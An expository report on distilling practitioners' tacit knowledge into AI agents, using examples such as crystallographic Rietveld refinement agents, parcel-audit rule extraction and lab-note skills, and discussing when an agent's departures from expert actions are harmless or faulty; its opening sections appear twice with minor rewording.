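# Distilling tacit expert knowledge into AI agents: when departures from the expert's actions are expected and when they signal a problem

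## What is taken from the expert, and what counts as a deviation

Distilling expert knowledge into an AI agent means building an experienced practitioner's judgement into a program that does the same work. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it with a tool and using the result to choose the next one. Practitioners often cannot explain how they decide, so developers use what practitioners leave behind, such as logs, settings, corrections and finished results.

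An agent built this way will sometimes do something its expert would not have done. Some of these departures are harmless, a few are improvements, and some are faults. Telling them apart requires first knowing what the developers took from the expert.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or judge but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells the example that opens his 1966 account, in which people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi also discussed the Identikit, a police collection of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness composes a likeness. The witness can convey the face this way, but only by matching each drawn feature against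 a remembered whole, a process nobody writes down.

Scholars disagree about how much of this knowledge can be extracted. According to Chuma and colleagues, the management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi treated tacit and explicit knowledge as two kinds of content that convert into each other, and Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content awaiting conversion. Polanyi held that people need tacit knowledge even to understand and apply explicit knowledge. He also thought that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example, which is roughly the hope behind learning from records. I am a little wary of the word "distillation" because it suggests that expertise is a substance that can be extracted, which fits Nonaka and Takeuchi's view better than the others.

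The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge in a way that is more useful to a developer. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he insists on three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. The bookseller's page at Chicago Reference for his 2010 book on the subject briefly defines them. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge to give and take with other road users.

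It follows, I think fairly directly from the definitions, that records of work carry these kinds unequally.

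## What is taken from the expert, and what counts as a deviation

Distilling expert knowledge into an AI agent means building an experienced practitioner's judgement into a program that does the same work. An AI agent here is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it with a tool and uses the result to choose the next one. Practitioners often cannot explain how they decide, so developers work instead from what practitioners leave behind, such as logs, settings and finished results.

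An agent built this way will sometimes do something its expert would not have done. Some of those departures are harmless, a few are improvements, and some are faults. Telling them apart first requires knowing what the developers took from the expert.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner can do or judge but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), is that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how they do it. He also discussed the Identikit, a police collection of drawn facial features from which a witness composes a likeness. The witness can convey the face this way, but only by matching each drawn feature against a remembered whole, and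 nobody writes that matching down.

Scholars disagree about how much of this knowledge can be extracted. According to Chuma and colleagues, the management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi treated tacit and explicit knowledge as two kinds of content that convert into each other, and Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content awaiting conversion. Polanyi held that people need tacit knowledge even to understand and apply explicit knowledge. He also thought that an art nobody can specify in detail passes from master to apprentice by example, which is roughly the hope behind learning from records. The word "distillation" fits Nonaka and Takeuchi's view better than the others, and we should be a little wary of it because it implies that expertise is a substance that can be drawn out of the expert.

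The sociologist Harry Collins offers a division that is more useful to a developer. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he insists on three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. A description of his 2010 book at Chicago Reference briefly defines each. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes somatic knowledge to balance and collective knowledge of how to behave among other road users.

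By these definitions, a record of work should capture relational knowledge best of the three kinds. If a technician always lowers the voltage when a reading starts to drift, the log contains that habit, and whoever finds it can write it down. Somatic knowledge appears in the log only through its effects. A log may show that the technician packed a sample evenly, but not how the technician's hands did it. This is a serious loss for a robot but a small one for an agent that works entirely through software. A log captures collective knowledge only in part. It contains decisions that followed the field's conventions at the time, including what colleagues would accept as good enough, but it can't replace the expert's membership of the field, which is how the expert would notice those conventions changing.

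### Rietveld refinement

Rietveld refinement, a routine task in crystallography, illustrates all of this on a small scale. A scientist directs X-rays or neutrons at a powdered material and records how strongly it scatters them at each angle, which gives a curve with peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the unit cell, the small box of atoms that repeats through the crystal. Their heights depend largely on where the atoms sit inside the cell, and their widths depend on the instrument and the grains of the powder. The scientist starts from a rough model of the crystal, computes the pattern it would give, and has software adjust the model until the computed curve is close to the measured one. Toby (2024), in *A simple solution to the Rietveld refinement recipe problem*, estimates that several thousand refinements or more are published each year.

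The software makes one quantity as small as it can:

χ² = Σ w (y_measured − y_computed)²

The sum runs over every point of the pattern, y is the intensity at that point, and the weight w is larger where the measurement is more certain.

However, the software cannot safely adjust every quantity at once from a rough start. A change in one quantity can compensate for an error in another, and freeing too many too early may push the fit to unrealistic values that later steps are unlikely to correct. So the crystallographer frees a few quantities, lets the fit settle, studies the plot, and frees some more. Toby writes that an experienced crystallographer can tell at a glance what to free next but has a hard time teaching a novice to do the same. If the computed peaks are to one side of the measured ones, the unit cell is probably wrong. If they are all too tall, the likely cause is the scale factor,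 a single number that multiplies the whole computed pattern.

Part of that glance is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because Toby was able to write it down as a calculation. For each quantity not yet freed, the software computes the slope of χ² just below and just above the current value. If the slopes have opposite signs, the quantity is already near its best value. If both slopes are large and have the same sign, the best value lies elsewhere, and the quantity with the largest slope is the next candidate to free. The crystallographer is still needed, because the largest slope doesn't always identify the right quantity. In one of Toby's examples, the larger slope belonged to a term for how the instrument widens the peaks, although it was more appropriate to fit the widening due to the sample.

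Crystallographers call the quantities in the model "parameters". But when we compare an agent with an expert, a "parameter" or "setting" is a value that either of them sets while working, such as which quantities to free at a given step or what kind of curve to use.

### Policies, trajectories and two kinds of distillation

A complete refinement is an example of a trajectory, the full sequence of situations, actions and results in one piece of work. The situation is the current model and its plot, the action is the choice of what to free, and the result is the new fit, which becomes part of the next situation. A policy π is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent chooses an action a in each situation s, so that a = π(s). The expert also has something like a policy, but it isn't written down.

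Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded expert behaviour instead of a hand-written reward, a formula for scoring work. It appeals to developers when good work is easier to demonstrate than to score.

In this report, distillation means any transfer of competence from a source, here a human expert, into an agent's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), prompt, rules or code. Most writing on AI uses the word more narrowly, for training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one so that the result takes less computing power to run. Developers can put any number of questions to a large model, including invented ones, and can often read off a probability for every possible answer. An expert's log holds one choice for each situation that happened to come up and doesn't record the options that came second. When a small model is trained on a large one, agreement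 with the large model is the target, so every mismatch counts as an error. A crystallographer's settings, by contrast, are a means to a correct crystal structure, and agreement with them is at best a sign that the agent is on the way to one.

Distillation need not involve any training. *Rongzai agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refines neutron data at the China Spallation Neutron Source. Li and colleagues wrote a specialist's experience into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any task, and connected the model to GSAS-II, an existing refinement program. The model picks a step, the program runs it, and the model then receives the new fit and a plot. Li and colleagues also went through the log of one refinement and marked which strategies came from the prompt. At first the agent relied on the prompt alone. When the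 fit stopped improving, it began to use strategies that were not in the prompt, such as holding strongly correlated quantities fixed to keep the fit from diverging. The agent therefore combined the specialist's expertise with what the language model already contained.

### One step and its purpose

The purpose of a step is the change it is meant to make in the work, and several actions may achieve it. For example, the peaks of a diffraction pattern sit on a background of intensity, much of it scattered by the sample holder or by disorder in the sample. The crystallographer fits this background to separate it from the peaks, and can then attribute the peak heights to the atoms.

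Recipes for novices almost always begin with the background or the scale factor. Toby explains that the background affects every point in the pattern and the scale factor affects every peak, so either one dominates the misfit while it is badly wrong. These recipes assume that the computed peaks already overlap the measured ones fairly well. If they do not, the unit cell needs adjusting first.

A crystallographer can fit the background in at least two ways, according to *Rietveld refinement guidelines* (1999), advice for newcomers from a commission of the International Union of Crystallography. They can choose points between the peaks, join them with straight lines and subtract the area underneath, or they can describe the background with a function, typically a polynomial, and let the software find its coefficients along with the other parameters. Both methods tend to work well on a simple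 pattern, where most peaks come down to the baseline, and a plot is enough to check the fit. One program offers two kinds of spline, a polynomial and a filter, according to CNR's *Background*, a help page from Italy's national research council.

Whether a different setting serves the same purpose depends on the diffraction pattern, because the two methods are not always interchangeable. When peaks are crowded and few reach the baseline, someone who subtracts the background usually has to re-estimate it several times. The *Rietveld refinement guidelines* warn that adding terms will not fix a polynomial with the wrong shape, and in that case subtraction is the better method.

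Even the order of steps is less settled than a recipe suggests. In the log that Li and colleagues published, the agent followed a rule that the background comes last, so it held the background constant for most of the refinement. It then fitted a polynomial with six coefficients, and later used eight and then ten. This order departs widely from the usual novice's recipe but is fully consistent with the rule the agent was following.

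### Comparing settings and comparing results

A deviation is any difference between what the agent did and what the expert did, or would have done, in the same situation, whether or not the agent made a mistake.

A deviation can be identified at the parameter level, by comparing the agent's settings at each step with the expert's, or at the outcome level, by comparing their results (the crystal structure, or how closely the computed curve follows the data). Both comparisons require choosing what counts as "the same". For results, crystallographers have a working convention, stated by Toby, that two values of a fitted quantity are indistinguishable if they differ by less than two standard uncertainties. The choice is harder for settings. For example, a polynomial with six coefficients and one with ten are the same if the comparison covers only the type of curve, but different if it covers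 the number of terms.

Crossing the two comparisons gives four combinations.

| Settings | Results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The agent fits the background with a six-term polynomial, as the crystallographer did, and both arrive at the same unit cell within its uncertainty. |
| Different | Same | The agent joins points between the peaks where the crystallographer fitted a polynomial. The pattern is simple, and the two crystal structures agree. |
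| Same | Different | The agent frees the same quantities in the same order, but from a worse first guess at the unit cell, which the log did not include. Its peaks miss the measured ones and the fit never recovers. |
| Different | Different | The agent frees everything at once where the crystallographer went group by group, and it ends with the atoms in different places. |

Results that differ from an expert's are not necessarily worse. On three of five samples, the best language model Li and colleagues tried produced a closer fit than either of two human specialists.

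### Copying actions or pursuing goals

An agent that reaches the expert's structure by another background method has reproduced the result without the action. Researchers who study how animals learn from one another call this emulation, and they use imitation to mean reproducing the form of the action. (Imitation learning, despite its name, is only a way of training on recorded behaviour.) Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, tested what makes a learner imitate or emulate.

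The experiment used two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top behind a bolt and a hole in the front behind a door. The top hole led to a barrier, so a stick could reach the reward, which lay in a tube, only through the front. A human demonstrator first removed the bolt and pushed the stick into the top hole, which achieved nothing, and then opened the door and fetched the reward from the front. An onlooker could see the barrier in the clear box but could not know from the opaque one that the first half of the demonstration was useless.

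Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda each had three attempts at one box, with three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the others. They then repeated this with the other box. Horner and Whiten measured the share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. Among the six animals that began with the opaque box, the median share fell from 59% with that box to 6% with the clear one. Among the six that began with the clear box, the median was 0% with that box and 8% with the opaque one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These six seem to have applied what they had learned about the inside of the clear box to the opaque one.

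Sixteen children aged three and four, at nurseries in Scotland, behaved quite differently. Their medians ran from 71% to 80%, regardless of which box they had or which came first. In a pilot, children had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main study she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room during each attempt, but they still used the top hole.

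The demonstrator opened the door by either lifting or sliding it, and the chimpanzees tended to use the method they had seen, even while many of them dropped the useless half of the routine. "Apes emulate, children imitate" therefore oversimplifies the contrast, because a learner can copy at one level of detail and not at another. The groups were also small, and a later objection is that poking a stick into a hole comes naturally to chimpanzees, so they may have learned where to act and supplied the action themselves. That objection weakens the claim that they imitated, but not the evidence that they are sensitive to visible causes.

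Each habit makes sense in some conditions. Emulation saves effort, and a learner who knows what a tool must achieve can find other ways to achieve it when circumstances change. But the learner has to see which actions produce the result. When the causes are hidden, copying everything is safer, though it includes a few unnecessary pokes. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may also have copied everything because they took the demonstrator's actions as deliberate, especially after seeing them three times. In an earlier experiment, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a mistake, and three-year-olds left the mistake out.

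A bare list of an expert's settings is closer to the opaque box than to the clear one, because a setting can matter even when it appears to do nothing. In the refinement that Li and colleagues logged, the agent freed a correction for absorption. This correction was more than 99% correlated with the scale factor, so the scale factor rose sharply too, and the values became physically impossible. The agent went back to an earlier version, explicitly fixed the scale factor, set the terms for the atoms' thermal motion to zero, and freed the absorption correction again. This time the values were generally reasonable. A learner who skipped "scale factor: fixed" because it appeared to do nothing would have omitted one of the two precautions the agent took before the second attempt.

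## Recovering judgement that experts do not state

A log of an expert's settings seldom includes the reasons for them, and without those reasons a developer cannot tell whether a setting was a precaution or a habit. Developers therefore also use interviews with experts, recordings of them at work, and notes they made at the time. Each source captures only part of the expert's judgement.

### Asking about particular cases

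The simplest way to find out how experts decide is to ask them, but general questions tend to draw general answers. In the critical decision method, associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, an interviewer therefore asks structured questions about one specific incident to learn which cues the expert relied on and how they reasoned.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University on a platform for collecting expertise, lists what interviews can add to routine records: observations that nobody wrote down, options the practitioner rejected, and conditions under which the usual procedure fails. A log of settings normally contains none of these. But experts in interviews answer from memory, already knowing how the case turned out, so the platform's developers mark interview answers as retrospective and try to separate what the practitioner knew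 at the time from what they learned later.

Interviews also capture only what experts can put into words. For a 2024 conference paper, researchers interviewed four expert maths tutors and produced a guide to answering pupils' mistakes. The tutor first infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip. The tutor then chooses a strategy from a list of ten (plus "other"), such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and identifies the intention behind it from another list of ten. The guide is a good inventory of the experts' options, but it does not link types of error to strategies, and a novice would mostly want to know how experts choose among those options.

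### Guidance from examples

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared this guide with one that a language model wrote from examples. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each ending in a pupil's mistake, with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to it. They asked the model to extract how the experts think, and it produced a list of steps. The version they tested had eight steps, starting with acknowledging the pupil's effort. Later steps included asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

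The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group different guidance, and had each person reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers measured how far the novice's average fell below an expert's for the same mistake.

Novices trailed the experts by 0.84 points without guidance and by 0.43 with the interview guide. With the guide written from conversations, the gap was −0.09, so novices and experts scored about the same. GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, and novices who used it trailed by 0.48. The conversations therefore seem to have supplied something that the model would not have written unprompted.

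The paper's title overstates this result. The conversation guide clearly beat the interview guide on caring, by 0.82 points, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from novices with the conversation guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". The tutors did mention encouragement in their interviews, but "Encourage the student" was one of many items on the list of strategies, whereas the model made it an instruction that a novice could follow at once. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the model fit its guide into three steps, like the interview guide, so part of it probably came from the form of the advice.

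In a companion experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General tutoring tips from two college websites did about as well overall as the guide derived from conversations. The tips did at least as well on caring but worse on usefulness, so the guide's specifically mathematical content had some value. GPT-4o's replies with the conversation guide also outscored the experts' own, which casts some doubt on the scale, because closing the gap to the expert means less if the expert is not near the top. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies ranked them similarly to GPT-4o overall (rank correlation 0.71), but agreed with it less on usefulness (0.54).

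### Recording experts at work

Recording experts at work avoids relying on what they remember or can explain. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a working system from raw recordings at a major Chinese logistics carrier. They recorded auditors reviewing liability for damaged parcels. An auditor consults several internal systems, approves or rejects an appeal, and assigns it to a category.

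Software on the auditors' computers logged the active window, every mouse click with a small screenshot around it, keystrokes, and browser events. It then split this log into cases by parcel number, which gave 555 trajectories from two auditors. A model that reads images and text turned 476 of these into usable decision records. The other 79 failed because of incomplete recordings or system errors. Each record lists the systems the auditor consulted, the key observations, a chain of reasoning, the decision, and the evidence for it.

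The model inferred that chain of reasoning from what appeared on the auditors' screens, so it is a hypothesis about what they were thinking. *KUPAS MASTER* stores such reconstructions separately from observations and from practitioners' own statements. This seems wise, because a later reader who finds an inferred reason and an observed click in the same record may take both as fact.

A language model then condensed the records into 62 rules. One rule routes a case to the path for packaging errors if the feedback mentions intact outer packaging and the original code was packaging damage. On 111 cases, five language models given these rules agreed with the auditors 69.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.3% without any rules and 73.3% with five worked examples instead. The first rules had captured what was obvious in individual cases, which the models could apparently work out without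 them.

### Learning from the rules' mistakes

Zha and colleagues improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round the agent applied the current rules to between 10 and 20 cases, and the researchers compared its decisions with the auditors'. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- Missing: no rule covered the case.
- Wrong: a rule matched the case but prescribed the wrong action.
- Conflict: several rules matched and prescribed contradictory actions.

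They then grouped the errors by cause and wrote one fix for each. Fewer changes carry less risk, because any change to the rules can break cases that used to come out right.

The fifth round was the most informative. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, and the six errors had two causes. A rule from the third round rejected any case that carried a code for shared liability. However, the auditing system shows the current code, which a reviewer may have changed during the audit, so a case that arrived as "packaging damage" could appear as "shared liability" because of the decision the rule was meant to predict. The researchers replaced the rule with an instruction to judge by the words reviewers use for their actions.

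They call this a "trap rule" and report two more. In one, reviewers put "C:" before a comment to show that they are reassigning liability, which amounts to approval, but no documentation explains the prefix. The other trap is to treat any action by headquarters as acceptance of the appeal. Headquarters may do something different from what the appellant requested, so the rule has to check whether headquarters accepted the specific claim.

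Zha and colleagues argue that experts absorb these conventions unconsciously and that no one-shot method could extract them. The claim about one-shot methods seems too strong, because each convention fits in a sentence once someone has found it. That makes it relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and an interviewer who asked about a puzzling case might well have heard about the prefix. The displayed code and the prefix also concern how to read what a reviewer has already done, so they are knowledge of a software system and its users more than of damaged parcels. Still, the researchers could see from the errors where to look, which they may not learn from an interview.

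With the refined rules, the five models averaged 78.9% on the 111 cases. The researchers had used the same cases to refine the rules, so this is not an independent test. They report 62 rules both before and after refinement, so the count doesn't indicate how much changed.

A practitioner later replaced the whole set with a four-rule decision tree, without going through the rounds of error analysis. Accuracy on the same cases fell to 66.8%, below the score with no rules. The practitioner knew the work well and wrote down what seemed important, but left out much that mattered.

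### Deployment and the held-out tests

For live use, a curator turned the rules into a 1,193-line Python program and revised it daily for 22 days. The program doesn't call a language model. It applies its rules in a fixed order and approves the many cases that contain some evidence but nothing decisive. Zha and colleagues report that the deployment covered 3,349 cases, which is exactly the combined size of their three labelled test sets. They drew two of these sets before the 22 days began.

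One of those earlier sets contains 1,462 cases that the researchers kept out of the daily revisions. The program's decisions matched the auditors' on 77.3% of them. Approving every case would have scored 76.6%, or about ten fewer correct answers. The program also rejected only 29% of the cases that the auditors rejected. According to a comment in its source code, rejecting too often is better than approving too often, because staff can revisit a rejection but cannot reverse an approval. By that standard, the program does not serve the audit's purpose very well, whatever its accuracy, because it approves by default and misses most rejections.

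The program scored 79.6% on the development set, against 72.7% for the earlier system built entirely on a language model. When the researchers sent the undecided cases to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell on all three sets because Opus rejected too many. The same refined rules scored 69.8% as a prompt for Opus, 9.8 points below the program, but the program also had 22 days of further engineering, so the gap does not isolate the benefit of writing rules as code. More fundamentally, auditors saw the agent's recommendation before they decided, so some of the agreement in all these figures may come from auditors following the agent. Zha and colleagues call for a blind study to find out how much.

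They also tested the rules as prompts on 139 separate cases that had played no part in the eight rounds.

| Model | No rules | First rules | Refined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

Both models agreed with the auditors most often when they had no rules. Approving every case would have scored 77.0%, about the same as Opus with the refined rules, and the Python program scored 74.1%. Zha and colleagues call the drop in agreement "authority displacement", where a strong model follows an explicit rule even when its own answer would have been better. Kimi K2.5, which started at only 50.4%, gained 22.8 points from the first rules.

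The refined rules helped in some ways that accuracy does not reflect. With them, Opus caught 90% of the rejections instead of 56% and chose the right category 48.0% of the time instead of 36.7%, but it also raised more false alarms. If missing a rejection is worse than raising a false alarm, an auditor might reasonably prefer the version with the lower accuracy. The advantage of having no rules also depends heavily on the cases. On the larger development set, Opus scored only 43.8% with a minimal prompt and no rules.

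The written rules included guidance to reject an appeal that disputes an earlier finding without offering new evidence, but the curator had not put this into the relevant part of the program. On the development set, it would have added less than the two points that the team required of a change. On the 139 cases, it would have recovered about six points. A rule that seldom matters on ordinary cases is easy to drop, although rare cases are where we most want an expert's help.

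### Notebooks and the writer's certainty

A notebook can preserve doubts and intentions that a screen recording misses, because the writer sometimes records them while working. But a note that "the second read may be unreliable" is not an instruction to delete that read. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how to turn laboratory notes into guidance for an agent while preserving the degree of certainty the scientist expressed.

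Each note that should affect later work gets one of three labels. FACT marks an unhedged assertion, JUDGMENT a tentative assessment, and SUGGESTION optional advice. The labels describe how certain the writer was, not whether the note is true, so a confident mistake is still labelled FACT. A program then copies each note, with its label and a link to the original text, into a skill, which is a document of instructions that an agent can load. No language model takes part in the copying, so anyone can check that it preserved every label. It did so for all 149 notes in the audit.

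Liu and colleagues name two errors an agent can make when it interprets a scientist's notes. "Uncertainty laundering" is turning a tentative note into a firm action, such as discarding a recording that the scientist merely doubted. "Directive loss" is failing to act on a firm judgement, for example by keeping part of a recording that the scientist wrote was invalid. An agent that sent everything to a human for review would avoid uncertainty laundering but would constantly commit directive loss.

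The test used 48 recordings from three nanopore experiments, in which an instrument measures electric current through a tiny pore. For each recording, an agent chose to keep it whole, flag it for review, raise the threshold for detecting events, cut it off at a given time, or skip it. Experts had decided on the right answers beforehand.

The researchers compared a simple list of actions with their full system, which checks that the notes authorise a drastic action and that the signal supports it. They also ran the full system with labels assigned by a language model instead of labels settled by people.

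| Experiment | Simple list | Full system, human labels | Full system, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many uncertain notes (17 files) | 29.4% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Signal lost to saturation (22 files) | 9.1% | 100.0% | 68.2% |
| Mostly firm notes (9 files) | 88.9% | 77.8% | 22.2% |

With human labels, the full system did far better than the simple list where caution mattered and somewhat worse where the notes were firm. This comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the writer's certainty, because the simple list also included the certainty labels. The systems differed in other ways too. The simple list came with instructions to take the most severe action that applied, while the full system had a more cautious prompt and extra checks.

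With model labels, performance collapsed in the experiment with firm notes. The model had found most of the genuine instructions in these notebooks but also marked many passages that were not instructions. In the saturation experiment, only 34.8% of the passages it marked were genuine. The careful copying then preserved those mistakes. Liu and colleagues also say they do not claim to recover expertise the scientist never recorded.

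### Putting the sources together

The platform in *KUPAS MASTER* combines interviews with work records. It divides each case into context, cues, judgement, action, boundaries and outcome, and marks a field as empty when its content is unknown. It uses these cases to build libraries of rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, corner cases and skills. For 20 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, accounting and mediation, it turned 1,576 files into 23,024 individual records and then into 13,113 shared items.

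Much can go missing in such a conversion, and the developers offer a useful way to express it. If *r* is a rule, let *D(r)* be the set of situations in which it applies: its conditions hold and none of its exceptions do. For a source rule *s* and the rule *e* that a model extracts from it, two sets should be empty:

B⁺ = D(e) \ D(s)  and  B⁻ = D(s) \ D(e)

B⁺ contains the situations that only the extracted rule covers, and B⁻ contains those that only the expert's rule covers. Suppose an expert asks for verification before assigning a cause, except when an emergency procedure applies. If the model omits the exception, every emergency falls into B⁺, and the agent will pause to verify when it should act.

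This conversion generally preserves procedures better than precise thresholds. An agent can learn from records that a technician checks the temperature before restarting a machine, but the technician's note may only say that the casing was "slightly hot". The KUPAS developers turn such a phrase into a range of numbers only if measurements or a reviewed definition support it. Without that support, the agent can learn which check to make but not what threshold the expert uses. Perceptual judgement poses a similar problem. Zha and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the errors that remained with their refined rules to visual evidence that their text-only agent could not access.

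The platform's developers tested it by asking three agents 177 professional questions. A plain language model scored 70.63 out of 100, a model that could search the original files scored 79.75, and one with the platform's libraries and skills scored 89.58. The developers reported these scores themselves, and a language model graded the answers. The rubric also gives 11 points for appropriate use of tools and skills, which favours an agent with purpose-built skills. The comparison with file search is still the more informative one, because both agents drew on the same source material.

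It is less clear how much of that material became knowledge that an expert would recognise. Two interview files for one mediator of workplace injury disputes produced 167 items. Review records for eight practitioners list 818 candidate items. People had finished verifying nine of these, and another 331 were waiting. Even when the agent gives a useful answer, the item behind it may have come from what the language model already knew rather than from the practitioner.

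### Many methods fit the same record

Even a complete and accurate record would not determine the expert's method. Suppose that it contains *n* situations and the action the expert took in each. The policies that fit it are

V = {π : π(sᵢ) = aᵢ for i = 1, …, n}

This set is called the version space. Its policies can do anything in situations outside the record. If there are *m* such situations with *k* possible actions in each, then kᵐ policies fit the record equally well. With two actions and 20 unrecorded situations, that is more than a million policies.

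Developers narrow the choice by preferring simple rules. This is sensible, but it can still lead them to the wrong rule. The rule about shared liability was simple and fitted the cases its authors had seen. Zha and colleagues describe their rounds of correction as shrinking the version space, the set of policies that fit the examples so far, because each error is a counterexample that rules out some policies. The set shrinks reliably only if a correction does not break cases the agent already handled correctly.

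They met this problem again when they applied the method to hearsay, the rule in American evidence law about out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert. A first revision of the instructions raised Opus from 73.7% to 94.7% on standard hearsay. It also lowered Opus from 92.9% to 50.0% on statements that a party offers for some other purpose. A second revision, which separated making a statement from reporting a fact, brought those cases to 100%. (The gains are somewhat flattering, because the researchers had looked at some errors from the test set when they wrote the first revision.)

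The number of cases limits which errors can turn up at all. If a policy is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the chance that *n* random cases reveal no error is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For a 5% chance of missing the error, this gives 30 cases at an error rate of 10% and 300 at an error rate of 1%. A single round in *Trace2Policy* had at most 20 cases. With 20 cases, there would be about a 12% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in ten. The calculation also assumes that the right answers are known, but Zha and colleagues trace about 40% of their refined rules' remaining errors to cases where the right answer was ambiguous.

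When several policies could explain an expert's actions, the most useful cases are those on which the policies disagree. Further cases of the same kind help less, because the policies may agree on all of them. Suppose a crystallographer fits the background last in every logged refinement. This could be a general rule, a rule for simple patterns only, or a habit from a template. Another twenty simple patterns would not distinguish these explanations, but one crowded pattern might. Similarly, reviewers on the KUPAS platform change one important condition, such as whether a measurement is available, and check whether the rule still applies.

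Other evidence can substitute for a missing case. If the expert says which options they rejected and why, that rules out policies that would have chosen the same action for a different reason. If the expert predicts the result before it is known, the prediction indicates what they thought the action would achieve. An expert's corrections of the agent are especially useful because they cover situations where the agent's policy is already known to differ from the expert's.

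The expert's purpose is harder to identify than the policy, because different purposes can recommend the same actions. This ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what a person was trying to achieve from their behaviour. The KUPAS developers mention it as an option but treat the preference it infers as a candidate rather than the practitioner's one true preference. In the refinement that Li and colleagues logged, holding the scale factor fixed kept it from compensating for the absorption correction. Someone who always fixed it because a template said so would leave the same settings in the log. These two reasons would lead to different choices on a sample where the scale factor and absorption correction were not correlated. If an agent freed the scale factor there, we could not tell from the log alone whether the crystallographer would object.

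## From copying actions to pursuing purposes

An agent can learn to fix the scale factor without learning why the crystallographer fixed it. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains an agent this way, treating each recorded situation as a question and the expert's action as the correct answer. This takes few resources and often works, but its well-known failures are the main reason developers try to give agents some representation of what the actions are for.

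### Behavioural cloning

Suppose that a record contains *n* trajectories of *H* steps each, and that at step *t* of trajectory *i* the expert faced situation sᵢₜ and took action aᵢₜ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the most basic version of cloning, which picks the policy with the lowest share of mismatches:

L(π) = (1/nH) Σᵢ Σₜ 1[π(sᵢₜ) ≠ aᵢₜ]

The last term is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 when they agree. A language model gives every possible action a probability, so its developers usually minimise the log loss instead, which is the average of −log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ). This loss is large when the model gives the expert's actions low probabilities. Developers call this training supervised fine-tuning.

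Both losses count every departure from the expert's actions as an error. Neither includes the result of the work, so a harmless substitute can receive the same penalty as a ruinous mistake.

### How errors compound

The loss also covers only situations the expert reached. Once the agent is working, its own actions determine what it faces next. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never reached, where the agent has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

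Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. The reasoning is short. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the agent is still in familiar situations, and suppose the worst, that the agent never recovers and loses one point at every step from its first mistake on. The chance that it has slipped by step *t* is at most *t*ε. Adding this up over *T* steps gives

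ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

which is of order εT². With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the sum is about 5 and the rounder εT² is 10. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be εT, or 0.1.

For many years researchers took this to mean that cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that the conclusion was too pessimistic. The older argument estimates the average rate of mistakes per step and then multiplies by the length of the task. Their analysis instead bounds how far the policy's behaviour departs from the expert's over a whole trajectory. Leaving out constants, and with each step worth at most one point, the two bounds on the shortfall are

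older: H² log|Π| / n    newer: H log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a task of 100 steps, the newer bound asks for about a hundredth as many demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given error rate, but a learner that uses the log loss can reach a lower error rate from the same record.

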